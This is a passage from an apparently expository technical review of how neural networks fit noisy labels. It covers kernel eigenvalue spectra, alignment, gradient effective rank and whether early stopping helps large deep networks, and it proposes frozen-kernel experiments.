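A tuned penalty on all the components performed best in all six settings, so the large gains from truncation were over a badly tuned penalty. This agrees with the earlier two-group calculation, in which ridge beat truncation because some of the signal lay in the tail.

On CIFAR-100, truncation did not help at 20% noise, but it added 1.7 points at 40% noise, 4.3 at 60% and 4.6 at 80%. A hundred classes can need up to 99 directions, so a small top space loses more of the signal than it would with fewer classes.

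Wang and Zhang also fine-tuned the last block of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels. Probes on the fine-tuned features did best with most or all of the components. But probes on the frozen features also did best with all the components in this setting, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the task.

### Language models and the spectral tail

Computing the full kernel matrix of a language model is usually too expensive. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, avoid this with a single number, the spectral position:

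$$\chi = \sum_k \gamma_k^2\, \frac{\lambda_k}{\operatorname{tr} K}.$$

Let $\gamma_k^2$ be the share of the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs that lies along eigendirection $k$. For squared loss, this gradient is the residual up to a constant. The sum $\sum_k \lambda_k \gamma_k^2 / \operatorname{tr} K$, where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$th eigenvalue of $K$, can be computed without the eigenvectors, because it equals the squared length of the gradient with respect to the parameters, divided by $\operatorname{tr} K$ and by the squared length of the gradient with respect to the outputs.

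In the two-group example with clean labels, the spectral position stays at 0.402 throughout training because the whole residual lies along the top directions. With 20% wrong labels, it starts at 0.146 and falls to about 0.002 within three steps, by which point almost all of the remaining residual lies in the tail.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2-style language models of several sizes on a collection of simple stories. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and fell further in the larger models, which also reached a lower loss. They found the same for models that predict the next pixel of an image. Since the models saw each training example only once, memorising examples cannot explain the lower loss. For these tasks, the tail seems to hold signal that a larger model can learn, so stopping training once the top directions are fitted would discard it.

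The lower loss of the larger models is better evidence of this than the spectral position, which could fall even if a model had learned nothing in the tail. Text is partly unpredictable, so some of the residual is noise that no model can remove, and this noise makes up more of the residual as a model learns the predictable part. If the residual were evenly spread over $n$ directions, the position would be $1/n$ whatever the eigenvalues, so it could fall towards $1/n$ as the share of noise grows.

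When Nikolaou and colleagues trained all the layers, the trace of the kernel grew by roughly a factor of ten. It stayed constant when they trained only the last layer of a randomly initialised network. The growth partly compensates for the small eigenvalues in the tail, because larger gradients speed up learning there. In a model trained on wrong labels, it would presumably also speed up the fitting of noise.

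Other work on language models measures the eigenvalues without the labels. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the small models GPT-2 and OPT-125M on several text-classification tasks. Accuracy tended to be higher on tasks where the NTK had a lower condition number, normally the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. But when the kernel was estimated from five different random samples, the smallest eigenvalue varied more than 600-fold while the reported condition number stayed between 26 and 37, so the reported number must depend mainly on something else. One also cannot tell from the eigenvalues alone where the labels lie. For example, the four photographs in the first section have the same eigenvalues however one labels them.

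### Gradients during memorisation

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, looked for signs of memorisation in the spectrum of the gradients instead of projecting the labels. They computed the gradient of each training example's loss with respect to the last layer's parameters. The inner product of two such gradients is the similarity of the two examples under the last-layer kernel, multiplied by the inner product of their prediction errors. The spectrum therefore depends on both the kernel and what the network has yet to fit. They subtracted the average gradient and used the effective rank to measure how widely the remaining variation was spread across directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, after scaling them to sum to 1. If the variation is equally strong in ten directions and absent elsewhere, the effective rank is 10.

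In networks trained on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the effective rank rose while the networks fitted the wrong labels and fell afterwards. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 29 with clean labels, 63 with 20% wrong labels and 97 with 60%. We would expect this if fitting random errors takes many weak directions.

At the peak, Bathula and Joshi removed one example at a time and recalculated the rank to find out which examples raised it. The table shows how many of the 100 examples with the largest effect had wrong labels.

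| Data and network | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | about 50% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | about 50% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | about 50% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with human errors, ResNet-18 | 39.7% | 94.4% |

A comparison of three groups in the first setting tested whether difficult images also produce this effect. Wrongly labelled images that the network had already memorised each raised the rank by 0.075 on average. Correctly labelled images with the highest loss lowered it slightly.

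People make systematic mistakes, which theory suggests can lie along the top directions, but many of the human errors in this dataset evidently behaved like random ones. The top 100 are the most extreme cases, though. When one wrongly labelled image was compared with one correctly labelled image, the wrong one had the larger effect on the rank only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for ResNet-18 with random flips. The human errors that did not stand out could be systematic ones that the network fitted early, but this measurement cannot identify them.

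In the runs with human errors, the rank began to rise 29 epochs on average before the test accuracy fell. This would be hard to use as a stopping rule, because Bathula and Joshi defined the start of the rise as the point where the rank had risen by 20% of its maximum increase, and the maximum is known only after training. For the vision transformer, the lead time also depended more on the chosen thresholds.

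### Alignment and cause

For a fixed kernel, alignment affects training speed by construction. In a real network, training on the labels can also change the kernel, so only a measurement made before training is unaffected by them. ResNet-20's rise from 52% to 97% on clean labels may have helped it learn, or may only be a result of what it had learned.

Alignment and good predictions can also both result from similar inputs having similar labels. Marreddy and Liu derive their relation between labels and eigenvalues from this assumption. Many learning methods do well on such data, including some that have little to do with kernels. Alignment would therefore correlate with accuracy across datasets even if a network did not learn one eigendirection after another.

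Experiments that change the spectrum are more informative. The frozen-feature study kept the images, features and wrong labels fixed and changed only the directions available to the probe, so its results show that the extra directions did harm under the default penalty. The random projections show that the order of the directions accounts for only part of this harm. Changing the step size, as Jiang and colleagues did, is less precise because it also changes how sharply the loss curves around the solution, which may itself affect the predictions.

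Nikolaou and colleagues draw a similar distinction for their own results. They argue that the fall in spectral position reflects the order in which networks learn. One reason they give is that the differences between model sizes remained when they scaled the weights to keep the amount of feature learning the same at every width. They propose interventions, such as holding the spectral position fixed during training, to establish how feature learning lets a model reach further into the tail.

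Alignment on the training set is also a poor guide to whether memorised noise does harm, which depends on the tail eigenvalues of the whole population. The two-group example with private features and the one with 200 shared tail directions have the same alignment, but interpolation does serious harm only in the second.

A more direct test would keep the images, network and noise level fixed, replace the clean labels with artificial ones, and add the same random errors each time. The test would vary the share of the artificial label vector that lies along the top eigendirections of the starting kernel. If alignment protects a network from noise early in training, accuracy at the best stopping time should rise with that share. If accuracy stayed high even for labels that lie mostly along eigendirections with small eigenvalues, the network would have to adapt its kernel to the signal faster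 than it fits the errors, and the starting spectrum would explain little of that accuracy.

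## Experiments that train networks on noisy labels to the end

We can test whether memorised errors harm a real network by continuing to train it after it has fitted every wrong label and tracking its accuracy on clean test images. In fixed-kernel theory, the errors can be harmful or harmless, depending on the kernel and the noise. Experiments from 2019 found a clear loss of accuracy. In October 2026, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found almost no loss in large, deep networks.

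### Early stopping on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST digits after replacing half of the labels with random ones. After a few iterations, the network gave nearly all the training digits their true labels, and its accuracy on test digits was high. After 200 epochs (passes through the data), it had fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy against the true labels had dropped on both the training and test digits.

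The network reproduced the 45% of training labels that were wrong, so the drop on the training digits was unavoidable. The drop on the test digits is the evidence that memorising did harm.

Li and colleagues also looked at the loss on individual examples. In a simulation with 400 inputs in two clusters, about 15% of the labels were wrong, slightly above the 12.5% limit in their theorem for these label values. After 80 iterations, the network's losses on the wrong labels were well above those on the right ones. After 4,500 iterations, it had fitted the wrong labels, and the two sets of losses overlapped. For an early-stopped ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the losses on original and replaced labels were nearly separate when 30% of the labels were random, but they overlapped at 50%. The loss can therefore help identify wrong labels, though less reliably as the noise grows.

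Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a larger residual network, on CIFAR-10 after changing a share of the labels to random wrong classes. They write in their introduction that early stopping reached 84% test accuracy with 60% wrong labels, but they measured about 79%. The method that reached 84% gives each training example its own extra variable.

| Training method | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
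|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, cross-entropy | 94.1% | 89.7% | 86.4% | 79.1% |
| Early stopping, squared loss | 93.9% | 90.0% | 85.9% | 78.7% |
| Extra variables, squared loss, last epoch | 94.3% | 92.3% | 88.9% | 83.9% |
| Extra variables, squared loss, best epoch | 94.3% | 92.4% | 89.0% | 84.0% |

With the extra variables and squared loss, training to the last epoch lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, compared with up to 0.8 points with cross-entropy. The table has no row for ordinary training run to the last epoch, so it does not show how much early stopping helped.

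In fixed-kernel theory, the extra variables amount to a ridge penalty. The gap of five points at 60% noise is larger than we would expect from that theory, which fits Hu and colleagues' view that this network was outside the fixed-kernel regime. They also trained a wide two-layer network to tell fives from eights and an eleven-layer network to tell aeroplanes from automobiles, and the weights of both moved little. On both tasks, ordinary training overfitted the wrong labels, while the extra variables and the distance penalty each did about as well as early stopping.

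### Width and density

A network's size also affects how much harm label noise does. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) varied the width of networks and their density (the fraction of weights that training may change). Test loss normally falls again as width increases past the double-descent peak. They found that with enough label noise, the loss then rises once more, so a network of intermediate width does best. They call this rise the final ascent.

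It appeared in two-layer networks on MNIST and in residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR images. Three things made it more likely:

- **A stronger penalty on the weights.** On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the loss followed the usual double-descent curve at a penalty of 0.0005 and showed the final ascent at 0.001.
- **Fewer examples.** With 60% wrong labels, the ascent appeared when they trained on a twentieth of the data, but not on half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10.
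- **Class-dependent errors.** With 40% wrong labels on all of CIFAR-10, class-dependent errors produced the ascent and symmetric ones did not.

Penalties normally protect against noise, so it is surprising that one makes the ascent worse. Xue and colleagues explain this with a linear network whose first layer is random and fixed, trained with a ridge penalty on many more examples than input coordinates. Let $\kappa = \sigma^2 d/n$ be the noise variance times the ratio of input coordinates to examples. At one setting of the penalty ($\lambda_0 = 1$ in their formula), fitted noise adds $0.21\kappa$ to the test error with one hidden unit per coordinate, $0.59\kappa$ with four and $0.98\kappa$ with a hundred.

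The cause is the ridge filter, $\lambda/(\lambda+\rho)$. Widening the network increases the eigenvalues $\lambda$ but not $\rho$, so the penalty has less effect on wide networks than on narrow ones. A stronger penalty helps networks of intermediate width and leaves very wide ones almost unchanged, which makes the rise between them steeper. In this model the rise would disappear if we retuned the penalty for each width, because a very wide network with the right penalty is the best possible predictor for such data. The final ascent is therefore stronger evidence against using one penalty for all widths than against width.

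In the theory, training only a random fraction $\alpha$ of the weights (the density) has the same effect as dividing the penalty by $\alpha$, so freezing half of the weights acts like doubling the penalty. The effect was larger in real networks. The best density gave a lower test loss than the best penalty, and wide, very sparse networks gave the lowest loss. Intermediate densities also did best for a large image network trained on car photographs with real labelling errors, at noise levels of 30% and 70%.

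These comparisons mostly concern test loss, which also rises when a network makes the same mistakes with more confidence. They compare networks of different sizes rather than one network at different points in training, so they do not show whether to stop training a large network early.

### Cats, dogs and automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová designed an experiment in which some labels follow a rule and the others can only be memorised. Their training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images had 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles. Each automobile got the label "cat" or "dog" at random and kept it throughout training. They measured the test error on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs. They also measured the memorisation error, the share of training automobiles for which the network's prediction differs from the random label.

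The simplest model was a convolutional network with frozen random features and a trainable output layer. The others were a two-layer network with both layers trained, convolutional networks of four and six layers, and residual networks of nominal depth 16 and 28. Each architecture had about 1, 10 or 100 trainable parameters per training image. The trainable networks minimised squared loss for 1,500 epochs, without a weight penalty or data augmentation. Each curve averages 28 to 30 runs on the same training set.

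In the frozen-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the network memorised the automobiles. The larger deep networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label, and the error hardly rose afterwards.

The frozen-feature model is a fixed-kernel method, so the earlier formulas apply to it. With one parameter per image, it is close to the double-descent peak. If all its tail eigenvalues were equal, the overfitting factor would be about 1.11 with ten tail directions per training example and 1.01 with a hundred. Real eigenvalues decrease from one direction to the next, so there are fewer effective directions and overfitting does more harm. The two-layer network also fits the theory. When a fifth of the labels are random, early stopping helps for the kernel of a wide two-layer ReLU network with a trained hidden layer.

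The result for deep networks is limited because the networks had not interpolated the labels by epoch 1,500, when the squared training loss was still positive and falling slowly. A network can reach zero memorisation error by having the right sign on every automobile, without matching the labels exactly. The exact theory often predicts that early stopping gains less than half a percentage point, which would be fewer than ten of the 2,000 test images. The experiment shows that early stopping has no large benefit for these networks, but it cannot distinguish a tiny benefit from none. Choosing the best epoch on the test images also favours early stopping, so the reported gaps are more likely too large than too small.

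Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then changed the recipe in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, random crops and flips, a decaying step size; five deep networks with 2.7 million parameters each, 6,144 images | Test error stayed on a plateau after memorisation, for up to 2,000 epochs |
| Different optimisers, step sizes and batch sizes | The gap between final and lowest error stayed smaller in large deep networks |
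| From 1,536 to 9,216 images, and up to 80% random labels, in a 16-layer residual network | The plateau's level changed a great deal, but the error did not rise much after memorisation |
| Random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs instead of automobiles, squared loss | The deeper networks at the two larger sizes were best after memorisation, but some then got visibly worse |
| Random labels on cats and dogs, cross-entropy with crops and flips | Test error stayed close to its lowest value |

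Moving the random labels to cats and dogs is the most important control, because automobiles look unlike the test images. If a kernel gave automobiles no similarity to animals, memorised automobile labels could not affect predictions for animals. A deep network that learns to distinguish automobiles from animals could come close to this. Cats and dogs are more similar to the test images, and the visible gaps in some networks when their labels are random suggest that dissimilarity partly explained why the random automobile labels did little harm.

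Even then, only about 10% of the labels were actually wrong. Oymak and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with 27 parameters per image on 50% wrong labels, and it got steadily worse late in training. Their network also lacked batch normalisation, which Boncoraglio and Zdeborová kept in their deep networks. Large, deep networks can therefore still need early stopping, but nobody has yet tested whether the noise level or the normalisation accounts for the difference.

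### Shallow networks that learn features

For shallow networks that learn their features, two analyses from 2025 favour early stopping, for different reasons.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of two patches. One patch is a fixed signal $\mu$ multiplied by the true label, and the other is a random background $\xi_i$, different for every image. Training builds up weights along the signal, with strength $\gamma$, and along each background, with strength $\rho_i$. The network's output on a training image, multiplied by the image's given label, is roughly $\gamma + \rho_i$ if that label is right and $\rho_i - \gamma$ if it is wrong.

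Every image contributes to the signal, but only image $i$ contributes to background $i$. The theorem assumes that $n\|\mu\|^2$ is comparable to $\|\xi_i\|^2$, so both strengths grow at similar speeds, with the signal slightly ahead. Eventually $\gamma$ is larger than every $\rho_i$, and the network predicts the true label of every training image. At this point the loss is below $\log 2$ on correctly labelled images and above it on mislabelled ones, where $\log 2$ is the loss of a network that gives both labels equal probability. If training stops here, the test error is at most $e^{-d/(Cn)}$, where $d$ is the length of a patch and $C$ is a constant. This bound is tiny because the theorem requires $d$ to be larger than $n^2$.

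To bring the training loss to zero, the network must then raise $\rho_i$ above $\gamma$ for a constant share of the wrong labels. Han and colleagues prove that the final test error is at least half the flip rate, or 5% when a tenth of the labels in each class are flipped. However, their test images reuse training backgrounds with some fresh randomness added, and memorising causes errors when a test image has the background of a mislabelled training image. On an entirely new background, the memorised parts would add up to only about $\rho\sqrt{n/d}$, which is $0.22\rho$ in their simulation with 100 images and patches of length 2,000. The proof therefore resembles Bartlett and Long's case in which test inputs come from the training pool, and it does not show that memorising harms predictions on new backgrounds.

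Han and colleagues also trained VGG, a deep convolutional network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped images fell at first and later rose to 100%. Its test accuracy stayed below that of the same network trained on clean labels. This gap shows how much the wrong labels reduced test accuracy, but not how much of the reduction came from training on them for too long.

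Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, find harm on entirely new inputs. Their inputs are random vectors, and the label is a function of one hidden direction plus noise. The network has $m$ hidden units, and the number of parameters per example stays fixed as $m$ grows. If the output weights start small, training passes through these regimes:

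| Training time | Training error | Test error | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Falls | Falls with the training error | Learns the hidden direction |
| Between a constant and $m$ | Falls slowly | About constant | Increases its output weights |
| Of order $m$ and later | Falls to zero | Rises | Fits the noise and loses the hidden direction |

The output weights have to grow to about $\sqrt m$ for the network to fit the noise. As they grow, the hidden units turn away from the direction they had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The final test error is that of a fixed-kernel method. The best time to stop is after the network has learned the direction and before the output weights have grown large. Doubling both the width and the number of examples roughly doubles the time before the network overfits. If the output weights start at order $\sqrt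 m$, the network largely skips the feature learning and generalises poorly.

These results come from a method of statistical physics and a Gaussian approximation of the network. Simulations of real two-layer networks matched the predicted curves well. The proven result is weaker, namely that overfitting cannot begin before a time of order $m^{1/4}$. For $m = 10{,}000$ units that is about 10, while the predicted time is of order 10,000.

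Both theories agree with the cats-and-dogs experiment on two-layer networks. Neither covers deeper networks, and Han and colleagues list those with residual connections and normalisation as an open problem. The delay in wide networks cannot explain the deep networks' results either, because in Montanari and Urbani's theory the test error rises while the network fits the noise, and the deep networks had already fitted all the random labels without such a rise.

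*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the harm in these models to memorising particular images. It starts with correct labels on two-patch images whose signal is weak compared with the background. Ordinary gradient descent fits the training set by memorising backgrounds, and its test error is at least 24%. If training instead flips a small, newly chosen random share of the labels at every step, the network cannot memorise any background strongly, because each image keeps pushing the weights in changing directions. The network still learns the signal, and the test error becomes very small. Fixed wrong labels always push in the same direction, so the network eventually memorises them.

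### Why deep networks might not need early stopping

One candidate is a kernel that changes during training. A deep network might strengthen the directions that carry the signal before it starts to memorise, and so reach a kernel close to the critical one. The alignment measurements show that such a change can happen with clean labels. But a changing kernel can also do harm. With noisy labels, ResNet-20 also built some of the errors into its top directions, and in Montanari and Urbani's theory the network loses its learned features late in training.

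A changing kernel is not necessary either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained Gaussian kernels of several widths on 3,072 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles. For some widths, the test error rose as the kernel memorised the automobiles, while for others the kernel reached interpolation with little or no rise in test error. The final errors differed considerably, and a kernel that gained little from early stopping was not always the most accurate.

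Another possible explanation is that a long tail of eigendirections absorbs the label errors harmlessly, as the private features do in the two-group example. This would explain why larger networks lose less accuracy, since more parameters allow a longer tail. But parameter count cannot be the whole explanation, because two-layer networks with about 450 parameters per image still lost more accuracy late in training than deep networks of the same size.

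The remaining explanation is depth, which may produce features that separate images more cleanly. However, the deep networks in the experiment also differed from the frozen-feature and two-layer models in other ways, including their use of batch normalisation, while the other models had no normalisation layers. Depth is also compatible with the other two explanations, because it would have to act through the kernel, either by giving it a better tail at the start or by changing it more usefully during training.

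### An experiment with frozen kernels

One could separate these explanations by freezing the kernel at different times. This means replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, which has a fixed kernel, and training that approximation on the same noisy labels until it interpolates them. The experiment would compare a copy with its kernel frozen at the random initialisation, a copy with its kernel frozen just before the network begins to memorise the random labels, and the ordinary network trained to the end.

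| Models that keep their test accuracy to the end | Explanation |
|---|---|
| All three | The starting kernel already has a harmless tail |
| The copy frozen before memorisation and the ordinary network | Early training builds a kernel with a harmless tail |
| Only the ordinary network | Changes to the kernel during memorisation prevent the harm |
| Only the two frozen copies | Changes to the kernel during memorisation cause harm |

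A test of depth should compare networks of two, four and six layers with the same number of parameters and the same normalisation. It should assign random labels to cats and dogs, with up to 50% of the labels wrong, the level at which ResNet-20 got worse.

Test accuracy alone would miss small effects, so it would help to train each model twice from the same starting weights, with two different draws of the random labels. The difference between the two models' predictions on new cats and dogs directly measures how much the memorised labels affect other images. In a fixed kernel, this difference is exactly $k(x, X)K^{-1}$ times the difference between the two label vectors, so the frozen copies would also show which eigendirections contribute to it. If fitting wrong labels in the tail does little harm, the difference should be small even though the two models disagree on half of the randomly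 labelled training images.
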